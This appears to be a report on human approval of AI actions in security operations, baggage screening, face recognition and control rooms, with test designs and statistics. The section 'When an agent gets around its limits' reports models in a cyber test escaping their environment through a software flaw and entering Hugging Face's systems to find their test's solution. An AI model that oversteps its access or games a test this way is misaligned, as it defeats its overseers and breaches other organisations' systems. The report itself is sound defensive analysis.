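| Add a second reviewer | 24 | 0 |

Skimming every request does slightly worse than approving a quarter of them unread, so the hospital gains nothing by making the analyst look at them all. Automatic refusal stops more wrong actions than any other option, but it also blocks 980 correct ones, some of which might have stopped an intruder.

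If low-risk requests no longer need approval, the analyst has 50 minutes of work an hour and the average wait is five minutes. The figure of 31 assumes that the low-risk requests include ten of the 80 wrong ones, and that she reviews the rest as carefully as before. Needlessly blocking ten internet addresses may matter much less than needlessly isolating one clinical server. Similarly, when a plant changes what its operators do, the NRC reviews the actions that matter more for risk in greater depth.

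Grouping requests works if many of them concern the same incident. If the 40 requests come from 16 incidents and each group takes three minutes, the analyst has 48 minutes of work an hour. The estimate of 24 assumes that she judges groups as accurately as single requests. But if she accepts a wrong diagnosis, she may approve several harmful actions at once, and the hospital would have to tolerate errors that occur in clusters.

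When a request runs out of time, the default can be something between full approval and refusal. The AI could temporarily block traffic between the medication server and the unfamiliar address while leaving the wards connected. That may give the analyst more time, though an intruder could switch to another address, and if the address belongs to the real backup service, the block would interrupt a backup. The hospital would have to authorise this step in advance and test it separately. This kind of default is a milder version of the nuclear rule that a plant needs an automatic backup when operators can't act in time.

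A second reviewer costs more but lets every request get a full review. If the two divide the requests at random, each is busy two thirds of the time and the average wait falls to two minutes. The hospital could save money by calling in the second reviewer only when necessary. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI that monitors operators for signs of fatigue or overload, which might help the hospital decide when to call her. A simpler signal, which the hospital already has, is the length of the queue. She has to arrive before the urgent request runs out of time, so the hospital should count the minutes it takes to reach her as part of the time required.

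## Cyber security and IT operations

Isolating a server takes a single command. Most of an analyst's work comes before that command, and AI systems now do much of that work. Studies of AI in security therefore tend to measure the analysis that leads up to a reserved action, and few measure whether people then take the right action in time.

### From alert to recovery

| Stage | What AI systems do | What people commonly keep |
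|---|---|---|
| Triage | Remove duplicate alerts, look up addresses and devices, draft a verdict | Closing the alert or passing it on |
| Investigation | Connect logs from several systems, suggest how an attacker got in | Deciding what happened |
| Containment | Recommend isolating a machine or disabling an account, prepare the command | Approving the action or carrying it out |
| Recovery | Suggest repairs and restarts | Changing production systems (those in live use) |
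| Reporting | Draft summaries for managers and auditors | Correcting and signing them |

SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that language models already help them draft summaries for executives, and some had tried them for incident reports. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025) followed analysts' use of a language model in a live SOC and found that they used it as an aid, consulting it when needed. Many of their questions were about what a command does, and an analyst who runs a command because of the AI's answer is relying on the AI for that action, even if the action is reserved for people.

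*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues) divides the work of a security operations centre (SOC) into 29 functions and rates how much thought, attention and coordination each one needs. It rates carrying out a security action as a good candidate for automation, because one analyst can do it with little thought. It rates choosing the action as needing slow reasoning by several people, and estimating its impact as involving staff outside the SOC. These ratings come from the researchers' framework rather than an experiment. If they are right, an organisation that requires people only to carry out the action has reserved the easiest step for them.

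The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on AI agents on 24 July. It expects agents to become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders, but recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, including those that may affect sensitive information, operational systems or critical business processes. The advice does not list isolating machines or disabling accounts, but cutting off a medication server clearly meets these criteria. The Directorate also says organisations should be able to review an agent's actions and reverse them if necessary.

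Like the six-agency guidance of May, the July advice tells organisations to start with low-risk uses. It then allows them to give agents more autonomy as "confidence and assurance measures mature". It sets no threshold for increasing autonomy, so a security operations centre (SOC) has to decide what evidence would justify letting an agent isolate a server.

### An AI assistant in a working SOC

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, observed an AI assistant in the security operations centre (SOC) of a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts during a 14-month study and built the assistant around the job they had learnt. When an analyst gives the assistant a ticket (the record of an alert), it checks whether the outside address has a bad reputation, finds the machine that contacted it and traces that machine to its owner. It then drafts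 a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can only read data, so it can't close a ticket or disable an account.

Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets. They reused some or all of its text in 98, but their verdict matched the assistant's in only 72. The assistant called 38 of the alerts benign and recommended no action for them. Analysts deleted its recommended action in 34 of the other 70, or about half. In two of these cases, someone had already taken the action.

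When analysts deleted the recommendation, they usually kept the rest of the assistant's draft, and the median similarity between the draft and the final report was still 94 per cent. A SOC that tracked only how much AI text its analysts reuse would greatly overestimate how often they follow the AI's advice.

Some of the disagreement arose because the assistant lacked information that the analysts had. It was uncertain about 15 alerts that the analysts closed as benign. All 15 came from one rule about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students on a university network routinely set up such connections, but this wasn't in any database the assistant could search.

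The study can't show how often the analysts were right, because nobody independently investigated the tickets. Some of the 34 deletions may have been wrong rejections. The assistant classed seven tickets as malicious that the analyst classed as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgement. In another ticket, the analyst asked where a suspicious web address came from and discovered that the assistant had invented it. The researchers take this as a sign of vigilance. But analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets, so other inventions could have gone unnoticed.

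Analysts hardly used the assistant until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They used it on three tickets in the first four weeks and on 105 in the next nine. A screenshot lets an analyst confirm that a search result is genuine, but it can't show that the assistant searched in the right places. By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A hospital that wants to compare the AI with current practice should therefore measure that practice before analysts get used to the AI.

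The study measured analysis and decisions about whether to recommend an action. It did not measure containment.

### Detecting attacks with and without a language model

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested people alone, a language model alone and the two together. Thirty-four people sorted emails into phishing and genuine messages. In a separate task, 24 people with a background in computer science sorted records of network traffic into intrusions and normal activity. Precision is the share of flagged items that really were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that were flagged. The F1 score combines them:

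F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Task | Measure | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| | Recall | 91% | 100% | 94% |
| | F1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Intrusion | Precision | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| | Recall | 59% | 50% | 75% |
| | F1 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

On both tasks, people working with the model had higher F1 scores than either people or the model alone, which is synergy. But the study used only six emails and four traffic records. The model's own scores match what it would get by flagging all three phishing emails and two of the three genuine ones, and by catching one of the two intrusions without a false alarm. One more or fewer mistake would change these scores a great deal. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. None of the participants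 in that task was a professional analyst, and the models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old.

In the study's intrusion task, participants changed a wrong answer to match correct advice 14 times and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice six times, so they rejected 30 per cent of the correct advice that could have helped them. They also gave up a correct answer for a wrong one five times. These counts leave out the times they resisted wrong advice, so they don't give a wrong approval rate. In the phishing task, people were more likely to follow the model's advice when it sounded certain.

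The participants only classified items. They did not have to consider how a mistake would affect the wards, so the hospital's analyst might need more evidence to isolate a server than they needed to label a traffic record "intrusion".

### Summaries of closed incidents

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied the summaries that SOC analysts write when they close an incident. Most of the researchers and all 18 analysts worked for Google, and the study used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. The team selected 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five categories, including phishing, malware and exposed passwords.

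Fifteen of the analysts first compared the original human summary of an incident with one by the model, without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons. The model had left out important details in 35 per cent of cases and made factual errors in 42 per cent.

Analysts then edited the model's drafts, and two colleagues compared the results with the original summaries. The colleagues preferred the edited drafts in 77 per cent of comparisons and the originals in 11 per cent. This probably overstates the benefit of the AI, because the editors knew they were taking part in a study, while the original writers were working on an ordinary day. Kramer and colleagues also had analysts write summaries from scratch during the study, which would have made a fairer comparison.

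The study used only closed incidents, so it involved no reserved action. But one analyst complained that a summary wrongly described a misconfiguration as fixed. If a SOC used such a summary to hand over an open incident, the next analyst might take a reserved action, such as reconnecting a server, while an intruder could still enter it.

### An exercise that included containment

CyberAlly, an AI assistant for defenders, was used in exercises that did include containment (Kim, Wang and colleagues, *CyberAlly*, 2025). In these exercises, one team attacks a simulated shipping port and another defends it. CyberAlly discards alerts that it classifies as duplicate or benign, so the defenders work only on the rest. For each remaining alert, it posts a summary, recommended actions and its reasons in the team's chat. The recommendations can include commands ready to run. Defenders then decide whether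 to open a ticket. The Cyber Security Research Centre, which the Australian government partly funds, supported the work.

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) report the results in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*. Each exercise had four attackers and ten defenders, and the port had 55 virtual machines. With CyberAlly, false alarms fell from 70 to 35 per cent, the typical investigation time from three hours to one, and the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. These are before-and-after figures, so the defenders' growing experience may explain part of the change.

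CyberAlly was supposed to need approval for major actions, but as the defenders came to trust it, they let it isolate machines with partial or full autonomy under agreed rules. Mohsin and colleagues report the fall to 90 minutes for attacks on the port's loading system and web server, during which CyberAlly used automated responses to isolate machines quickly. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from removing the approval step. The hospital could not expect the same gain if it let only its analysts isolate machines.

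The defenders also had to reverse some of CyberAlly's "unintended blocks". A SOC would need to know how many there were and how long they lasted to decide whether the faster response justified them. CyberAlly's results thus concern the reserved action more directly than those of the university, phishing or Google studies, but they don't include rates of wrong approvals or wrongful outages.

### Response times

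Microsoft ran a randomised trial of Security Copilot with 149 novice analysts. According to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, those with the AI worked 25.9 per cent faster at the same accuracy. They also did 7 per cent better on accuracy. Ndichu and colleagues point out that Microsoft sells the product, that participants knew whether they had the AI, and that no independent team has repeated the trial. Experienced analysts may gain less because they already know where to look.

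The university SOC study measured times from real work but had no control group. The three analysts who used the assistant most closed tickets in a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes. Before they had it, the first had estimated 10 to 20 minutes per ticket, the second about 15, and the third 8 for a routine ticket or 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues conclude that the assistant saved 30 to 50 per cent of their time. For the third analyst, the saving depends heavily on how many tickets were complex. The US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research funded the study.

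Ndichu and colleagues propose a simple measure of whether AI speeds up an investigation:

net investigation velocity = time without AI / (AI's working time + checking + switching between tools + remaining work)

A velocity above one means the AI saves time. Suppose an investigation at the hospital takes ten minutes without AI. With AI, the system works for three minutes, and the analyst spends two minutes checking its report, half a minute switching and one and a half minutes on the rest. The total is seven minutes, for a velocity of about 1.4. If the report is wrong and the analyst needs eight minutes to check it, the total rises to 13 minutes and the velocity falls below 0.8.

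The three minutes the AI takes to produce its report matter more for an urgent action than for routine work. An analyst with a queue of minor tickets can handle another one while she waits, but an intruder on the medication server can use those minutes to reach other machines. An AI could therefore save a SOC a lot of staff time without speeding up isolation.

### How researchers usually test security AI

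Most researchers have tested things that are easier to study than a person's decisions. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 87 studies of AI that filters, ranks, connects or explains security alerts. Nine used data from a real security operations center or observed a system in use there. Another 65 relied on public data sets or simulations, and 13 had limited or artificial data or no measurements at all.

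The researchers also sorted the studies by the role they gave to people. In 55 of the 87, the AI screened alerts without feedback from an analyst while it ran. In 25, it supported an analyst's decision, and in seven, people and AI adapted to each other. These figures give only an approximate count of model-only evaluations, because they describe the systems rather than the tests. An assistant built for analysts can still be tested without them.

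Public data sets also contain far too many attacks. In some popular ones, about a fifth of the records are attacks, but in one large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. Suppose an AI catches every attack and wrongly flags one per cent of harmless records. On a data set with 20 per cent attacks, 96 per cent of its warnings will be right. In the large SOC, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack, so only one per cent of its warnings will be right. An analyst who trusts the AI because of its test results would then have to reject nearly everything it proposes.

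### AI that isolates too much or too little

Two tests of AI defenders working without people show why a security operations center (SOC) has to measure outages as well as attacks. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a dry run in which a language model chose responses to a real attack on a test network, but the system only recorded them. In eight minutes, the model issued 469 actions, of which only 18 were correct. In 313 of them, it tried to isolate the defenders' own machine. Five would have deleted an account that the network's certificate authority depends on, which would have destroyed the authority. Machines on the network prove their identity with digital certificates that the authority issues.

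The model, GPT-4o mini, was small and already old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models would do. But human approval would not have made this system safe, because requests came at almost one a second, too fast for any analyst to read.

The researchers then had the model work from selected signals instead of the raw logs. It issued four correct actions in seven minutes and contained the attack. An analyst could easily review four requests. But four correct actions are weak evidence of reliability. Even if the actions were independent, a system that was wrong half the time would get all four right once in 16 attempts.

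The AI defender in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) had the opposite tendency. In a simulated network, it set up decoys and analysed the attack but avoided restoring compromised machines. The researchers suspect their instructions caused this, because they had told the model that restoring a machine interrupts its users' work. A small change in the instructions might therefore shift an AI from causing needless outages to missing attacks, so a SOC should repeat its tests after such a change.

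### When an agent gets around its limits

IT operations teams also reserve changes to production systems, such as restarting a service or deleting an account, for human approval. An approval step protects those systems only if the AI agent can't reach them another way. In its July advice, the Australian Signals Directorate describes a recent case in which AI agents reached a live system they were not supposed to touch.

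OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, and had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict risky cyber activity. The models were supposed to stay inside a test environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software that OpenAI hosted and used it to help them connect to the internet. They then got into Hugging Face's systems, where researchers share AI models and data, to look for the solution to their test.

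The Directorate reports unauthorised access, not damage or an outage, and the models were taking a test rather than maintaining a service. The failure still matters for IT operations because the models got out through software in their environment, and a rule requiring approval for certain commands does not stop an agent that finds a route without them.

The Directorate used the case to reinforce its advice that organisations should give agents the fewest permissions they need, isolate them, strictly control their connections to other systems, monitor what they do and keep a way to halt them. At the hospital, the network equipment should reject isolation commands from the AI's account, because hiding the "isolate" button from the AI would not be enough. The analyst's password should also not be stored on any machine the AI can reach.

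### A test plan for isolating a server

A hospital wants to know whether its AI helps analysts isolate the right server in time. Testing this takes more analysts than the hospital employs, so it runs the test with three other hospitals. The four hospitals provide 40 analysts and a copy of a hospital network with a medication server, ward computers and a backup service.

**Cases.** Each analyst handles 12 staged cases with the AI and 12 different ones without it, over several shifts. In half of the cases, testers attack the server. In the other half, something harmless looks like an attack, such as a new backup service or an authorised security scan. The AI's reports are wrong in a third of its cases:

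| What is happening | What the AI reports | Cases per analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Correctly recommends isolating the server | 4 |
| Attack | Calls the activity harmless | 1 |
| Attack | Names the wrong server | 1 |
| Harmless activity | Correctly recommends no action | 4 |
| Harmless activity | Recommends isolating the server | 2 |

The testers mix in about 90 routine alerts that the AI gets right, which lowers its error rate to four per cent and makes the mistakes less conspicuous. The attacks follow a script so that they are the same with and without the AI. Depending on the attack, the intruder reaches another machine ten minutes, 20 minutes or an hour after entering the server. Testers play the ward nurse and the backup team by telephone.

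**Arms.** Analysts work as they do today in one arm and with the AI in the other. Half the analysts start in each arm. Every case appears in both arms, but no analyst sees the same case twice. The testers also run a diagnostic arm in which the AI isolates servers in the copy by itself, since no patient depends on them.

**Outcomes.** The testers record three:

- *Attack spread*: the share of attacks in which the intruder controls another machine within 90 minutes, and how many machines.
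- *Wrongful outage*: the share of harmless cases in which the analyst isolates a server, and how many minutes the wards go without their records. Testers count healthy servers isolated during an attack separately.
- *Time*: the minutes from the first alert until the isolation takes effect, with the arrival of the AI's report marked.

**Pass criteria.** The hospitals agree on these limits before the first session, and the AI has to meet all of them:

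| Outcome | The AI passes if |
|---|---|
| Attack spread | The whole 95 per cent interval for the difference shows fewer attacks spreading with the AI |
| Wrongful outage | The same kind of interval rules out an increase of ten percentage points or more |
| Attacks that the AI gets wrong | The share that spreads is at most ten points higher than without the AI |
| Time | At least 90 per cent of correct isolations take effect within 15 minutes of the alert |

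The limit for wrongful outages is ten points to allow for sampling error. Each arm has 240 harmless cases, and if analysts isolate a server in ten per cent of them, the margin of error on the difference between the arms is about five points either way. An AI that caused no extra outages would then fail more than half the time with a limit of five points, but pass about 95 per cent of the time with a limit of ten. The harmless cases are also designed to look like attacks, so an increase in wrongful outages in the test would mean a much smaller increase across all the alerts in an ordinary month.

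The test can detect only a large benefit. If 30 per cent of attacks spread today, an AI that cut this to 15 per cent would almost certainly pass, but one that cut it to 25 per cent would usually fail. The hospitals must also weight the results to match how often the AI is wrong in real work, which widens the margins of error slightly. The limit for attacks that the AI gets wrong is the least certain, because each arm has only 80 of them. If the AI narrowly fails there, the hospitals should run more of these cases before rejecting it.

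The remedy depends on whether the system exceeds the limit on wrongful outages or the limit on time. If analysts isolate too many healthy servers, the hospitals could require a call to the backup team unless the address is on a list of known attackers. If analysts isolate the right servers too late, the hospitals could let the AI block traffic to the unfamiliar address until an analyst decides. Either change creates a new system, which the hospitals should test on new cases against the same limits.

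## Baggage screening and identity checks

At an airport checkpoint, an X-ray system may mark a bag as suspicious, and a screener decides whether to clear it or send it to be searched. In face recognition, software proposes that two photographs show the same person, and a reviewer confirms or rejects the match. Both jobs consist of many short decisions that have right answers, so researchers have measured them more thoroughly than most other work people do with AI.

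### How a screener handles an alarm

An explosives detection system analyses the X-ray image of a cabin bag and draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosives. The screener judges any framed area and searches the rest of the image for guns, knives and any bomb the system missed. Many airports give her 15 seconds for this. If she suspects a threat, a colleague tests the bag for traces of explosives or opens it.

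Some countries let the screener dismiss an alarm after looking at the image (the industry calls this "on-screen alarm resolution"). Most send every bag with an alarm straight to search ("automated decision"). A person still clears these bags, but only after a further check.

### Screeners with and without the system

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested on-screen alarm resolution with bombs hidden inside laptops and other electronic devices. They analysed the decisions of 98 professional screeners, who each judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. One group saw the devices in separate trays without a detection system, a second saw the same trays with the system's alarms, and a third had the alarms but saw the devices inside packed bags, where bombs are harder to see. Experts simulated the system by placing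 red frames by hand, so that it marked 12 of the 16 bombs (75 per cent) and gave false alarms on nine per cent of the other images.

Screeners dismissed 42 per cent of the true alarms on trays and 54 per cent of those on bags. They also missed 60 per cent of the bombs without an alarm in trays and 82 per cent of those in bags. For trays, the share of bombs that screeners and system detected together was therefore

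0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.535

or about 54 per cent. For bags it was 39 per cent. Screeners who had the system found more bombs in trays than those without it, but the system alone would have found more still. The alarms also nearly doubled the share of harmless trays that screeners rejected, although this share was no higher than the system's own false-alarm rate.

Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed the unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the absence of a mark. That is plausible, but each group with the system was shown only four such bombs, and these may just have been hard to see.

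Whether a screener improves on the machine depends heavily on the type of bomb, and people did much better with bombs they had learnt to recognise. In a later experiment, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*) analysed 99 screeners whose system again marked 75 per cent of bombs. These bombs were not built into electronic devices, and trained screeners can learn to spot their wires and detonators. The screeners found 90 to 93 per cent of them. Even if they accepted every true alarm, they must have found at least 60 per cent of the bombs that the system missed.

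The 2025 experiment also found that the system could make screeners worse at finding knives, which it was not built to detect. In some groups, the system wrongly marked a harmless object as a possible explosive while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. Screeners in those groups had a knife detection rate about eight percentage points lower than screeners whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. They may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the marked object. A test of the system's accuracy with explosives would not detect this effect.

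### Why screeners dismiss true alarms

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, varied alarm reliability in a test with 122 screeners. CASRA, the Zurich research centre that ran the study, described the results in its newsletter, *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). One simulated system marked 86 per cent of explosives but also 20 per cent of harmless bags. Screeners dismissed about half of its true alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like harmless organic material.

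About 30 per cent of this system's alarms were right, and screeners accepted 28 per cent of them. Another system found fewer explosives (60 per cent) but gave false alarms on only five per cent of harmless bags. Half of its alarms were right, and screeners accepted 48 per cent. Screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, but they still dismissed many true alarms. People tend to do this after many false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

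Accepting alarms about as often as they are right is a poor policy, because missing a threat is much worse than searching a harmless bag. If an alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being right, the screener should order a search unless the image clearly shows something harmless.

At a real checkpoint, alarms are right much less often than in the experiment. If h is the share of explosives that set off an alarm, f the share of harmless bags that do, and t the share of bags that contain explosives,

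P(explosive, given an alarm) = ht / (ht + f(1 − t))

According to CASRA, one to two per cent of the images a screener sees contain real or simulated explosives, nearly all of them artificial threats inserted by software or carried by undercover testers. Among 10,000 bags at one per cent, the 86 per cent system marks 86 of the 100 with explosives and 1,980 of the 9,900 without. Only about four per cent of its alarms are right. The last row of the table uses an invented rate for real bombs:

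| Bags with explosives | Alarms that are right: 86% detected, 20% false alarms | Alarms that are right: 60% detected, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 20% |
| 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 830,000 |

Reducing false alarms makes a system far more credible than improving detection does. When two per cent of bags contain explosives, eight per cent of the alarms are correct for the system with an 86 per cent detection rate. Detecting every explosive would raise that share only to nine per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20 to five per cent instead would raise it to 26 per cent.

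Overall accuracy hides this. The researchers call the system in the 2022 experiment reliable, and it was right about 90 per cent of the time. But only about four per cent of the images contained a bomb, so a system that never gave an alarm would have been right about 96 per cent of the time.

### Searching every bag with an alarm

After both later experiments, the researchers recommended sending every bag with an alarm to search, while screeners continue to look for threats the system has missed. The 2022 results allow a rough estimate of what this would gain and cost:

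| | Trays | Bags |
|---|---|---|
| **Bombs sent for search** | | |
| System alone | 75% | 75% |
| Screener may dismiss alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Search after every alarm, screener checks the rest | 85% | 80% |
| **Harmless items sent for search** | | |
| System alone | 9% | 9% |
| Screener may dismiss alarms | 9% | 3% |
| Search after every alarm, screener checks the rest | 17% | 12% |

The estimate assumes that screeners would treat images without an alarm as they did in the experiment. Under that assumption, screeners and the system together find more bombs than the system alone, because screeners can flag bags the system didn't but can't clear bags it did. This also leads to more searches. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20 per cent of bags but thinks airports could manage five per cent without extra staff. Newer computed tomography scanners, which produce a three-dimensional image,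 may keep false alarms below five per cent.

EU law has moved in the same direction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a further screening method after an explosives alarm, unless the equipment was installed before July 2023 and is used without software that detects other prohibited items. With that equipment, a screener may still dismiss an alarm by looking at the image if she can tell what the object is.

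### When nobody looks at the image

The same regulation lets airports use software to decide which images people see. When a bag goes through an explosives detection system, either a screener must view the image or automated prohibited items detection software must analyse it. A person must resolve any alarm the software raises, but a bag that triggers no alarm can pass without anyone looking inside it.

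The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) added automated detectors of prohibited items to its official equipment list in 2026. The July list (ECAC, 2026) contains systems from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, dated January and April. Both systems meet the first of three performance standards. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports that the Smiths system is approved for "alarm-only screening workflows". But ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes the listing as the result of laboratory tests and leaves approval to each country's aviation security authority.

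The American Transportation Security Administration (TSA) joined the European testing programme in June 2025. A year later, SeeTrue (2026) announced that the TSA had assessed its software in Nashville in a process called "Image on Alarm Only". In July, SeeTrue said that the software had received TSA certification for one scanner and was in use at several airports serving World Cup cities. Both announcements are company press releases that give no detection rates, so they are evidence that the software is being adopted but not of how well it works.

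When screeners see only the images that set off an alarm, they are spared thousands of harmless ones, and a larger share of the images they do see will contain a threat. But they can no longer find what the software misses, so the software's own detection rate matters more. If the system in the 2025 experiment had chosen the images, screeners could have found at most 75 per cent of the bombs, instead of 90 to 93 per cent. The new software may be much better than that simulated system.

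### How software proposes a face match

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates a score for how similar two lists are. The operator sets a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score is above it. Lowering the threshold produces more true matches but also more false ones.

In verification, face recognition software compares a person with one claimed identity, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. In identification, it searches a whole database and usually returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. A reviewer then decides whether any candidate is the right person.

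Searches of large databases produce many false candidates. If the software wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, a search of a million photographs will return ten wrong people on average. If the person in the picture isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. The wrong candidates are the people the software scores as most similar to the person in the picture, so they are likely to be hard for the reviewer to rule out too.

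### How a proposed match changes the reviewer's judgement

Fysh and Bindemann asked participants to compare pairs of faces that carried labels from an invented algorithm. The labels were right in 60 per cent of trials, wrong in 20 per cent and "unresolved" in the rest. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), participants were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore it. In the 2025 paper's own study, people relied on the software more under time pressure. The medical experts who estimated tumour cells did not reverse their answers more often when hurried, so the effect may depend on the task.

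Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw an identity decision, which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to a person. The decision shifted the ratings by a similar amount in both cases, so automation bias is not the whole explanation. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a stronger effect when the faces were covered by masks, which make the comparison harder.

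Modern software is often much better than the average person at matching faces, as *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) points out. But the few experiments that showed people the software's answers suggest that people are bad at correcting its errors and at deferring to it when they would have been wrong themselves.

Researchers have had better results when the person and the software judge separately. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) collected separate ratings of the same pairs of faces from trained examiners and software, then combined them. One examiner's ratings combined with the best algorithm's were typically more accurate than either alone, and more accurate than two examiners' combined ratings.

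Averaging helps because one rating's error can offset the other's. If both ratings have errors with standard deviation s, and r is the correlation between those errors,

standard deviation of the average's error = s × √((1 + r) / 2)

Averaging the reviewer's and the software's answers reduces the typical error by 29 per cent if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0). If the reviewer sees the software's answer first and the correlation rises to 0.8, the reduction is only five per cent.

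Hiding the score may not be enough to keep the reviewer's judgement independent. If she sees only pairs that the software has matched, she knows its answer as soon as a pair appears. An organisation can avoid this by mixing in similar-looking pairs that the software rejected, though reviewing them takes some of her time.

### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on the system's identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

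The rule doesn't cover verification, such as unlocking a phone with a face, or identification at close range. In one of the European Commission's examples, a stadium uses a camera at its entrance to identify banned visitors, but the system is not remote because people have to step in front of it. If the system mistakes a visitor for someone else, this article doesn't give the visitor a right to a second reviewer.

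The word "separately" rules out a single joint decision, but two people can make separate decisions after reading the same wrong answer on the same screen. Suppose that half of the software's false matches are obvious and half are look-alikes. A reviewer who has not seen the software's answer confirms five per cent of the obvious ones and 35 per cent of the look-alikes, or 20 per cent overall. If two such reviewers never confer, the share of false matches that both confirm is

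(0.05² + 0.35²) / 2 = 0.0625

or about six per cent. Multiplying their overall rates would give only four, because it ignores the fact that the look-alikes tend to deceive both.

If both reviewers see the word "match" first, and their rates rise to 10 per cent for obvious errors and 60 per cent for look-alikes, 18.5 per cent of the false matches will get past both reviewers. That is almost as many as would get past one reviewer who had not seen the software's answer, so the organisation would pay for a second person and get little extra protection.

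Showing the second reviewer her colleague's decision could make this worse, since the volunteers in Howard's experiment were swayed by both people and computers. Each reviewer should record a decision before seeing the other's. To check whether this works, the organisation can give both reviewers the same seeded false matches and count how many both confirm. It should also count rejected true matches, because if each reviewer independently rejects 10 per cent of true matches, requiring both to agree will reject 19 per cent.

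## Control rooms for power, rail and air traffic

In a control room, unlike in airport bag screening, each decision changes the situation the operator faces next. If a grid operator reduces the load on one power line, more current flows through others, and if a dispatcher holds one train, the trains behind it may have to wait too. An assessor therefore has to score both whether the decision looked right at the time and what happens to the network afterwards.

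### What the operators decide

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) compares the three settings. It draws on a workshop with organisations that run such networks, including the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air traffic service.

Grid operators watch for congestion, which occurs when more power flows through part of the network than it can safely carry. An overloaded line heats up and expands, and if nobody intervenes, it disconnects automatically. Operators can switch connections to reroute power, redispatch (tell some power stations to produce more and others less), limit consumption or use batteries. The grid should also stay within its limits if any one element fails, a condition engineers call N − 1. Operators currently work out most solutions from experience and check them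 in a simulator. The proposed AI assistant would recommend actions, and the operator would choose.

After a disruption, railway staff change a train's speed, route or platform. Railways are exploring two ways to use AI for this. In one, an AI assistant suggests new schedules or checks the dispatcher's. In the other, the AI reschedules trains by itself, and a supervisor adjusts its settings, such as which trains have priority. The action reserved for people is then changing the settings rather than rerouting trains. A wrong setting can affect every train until someone notices, so a test should measure how long supervisors take to notice one.

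Air traffic controllers issue clearances, which are instructions to pilots to climb, descend or turn. Controllers' current tools point out possible conflicts between aircraft but don't suggest how to resolve them, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Eurocontrol's ARGOS comes closest to automating these decisions but is still a prototype.

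Control-room supervisors decide when to split a busy area of airspace into smaller sectors and when to merge them again. Mussi and colleagues describe an AI that could recommend such changes, make them with the supervisor's consent, or make them alone and let her revise them afterwards. The change is still a reserved action if the AI needs her consent, but not if she can only revise it afterwards.

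### What the three settings share

The most obvious difficulty these control rooms share is that a single decision can affect the rest of the network. Suppose a dispatcher lets an express train go first, which saves it eight minutes. A freight train then reaches a junction late and delays five other trains by three minutes each. The express is on time, but the network has lost seven minutes overall. A test that scored only the express would count the decision as a success.

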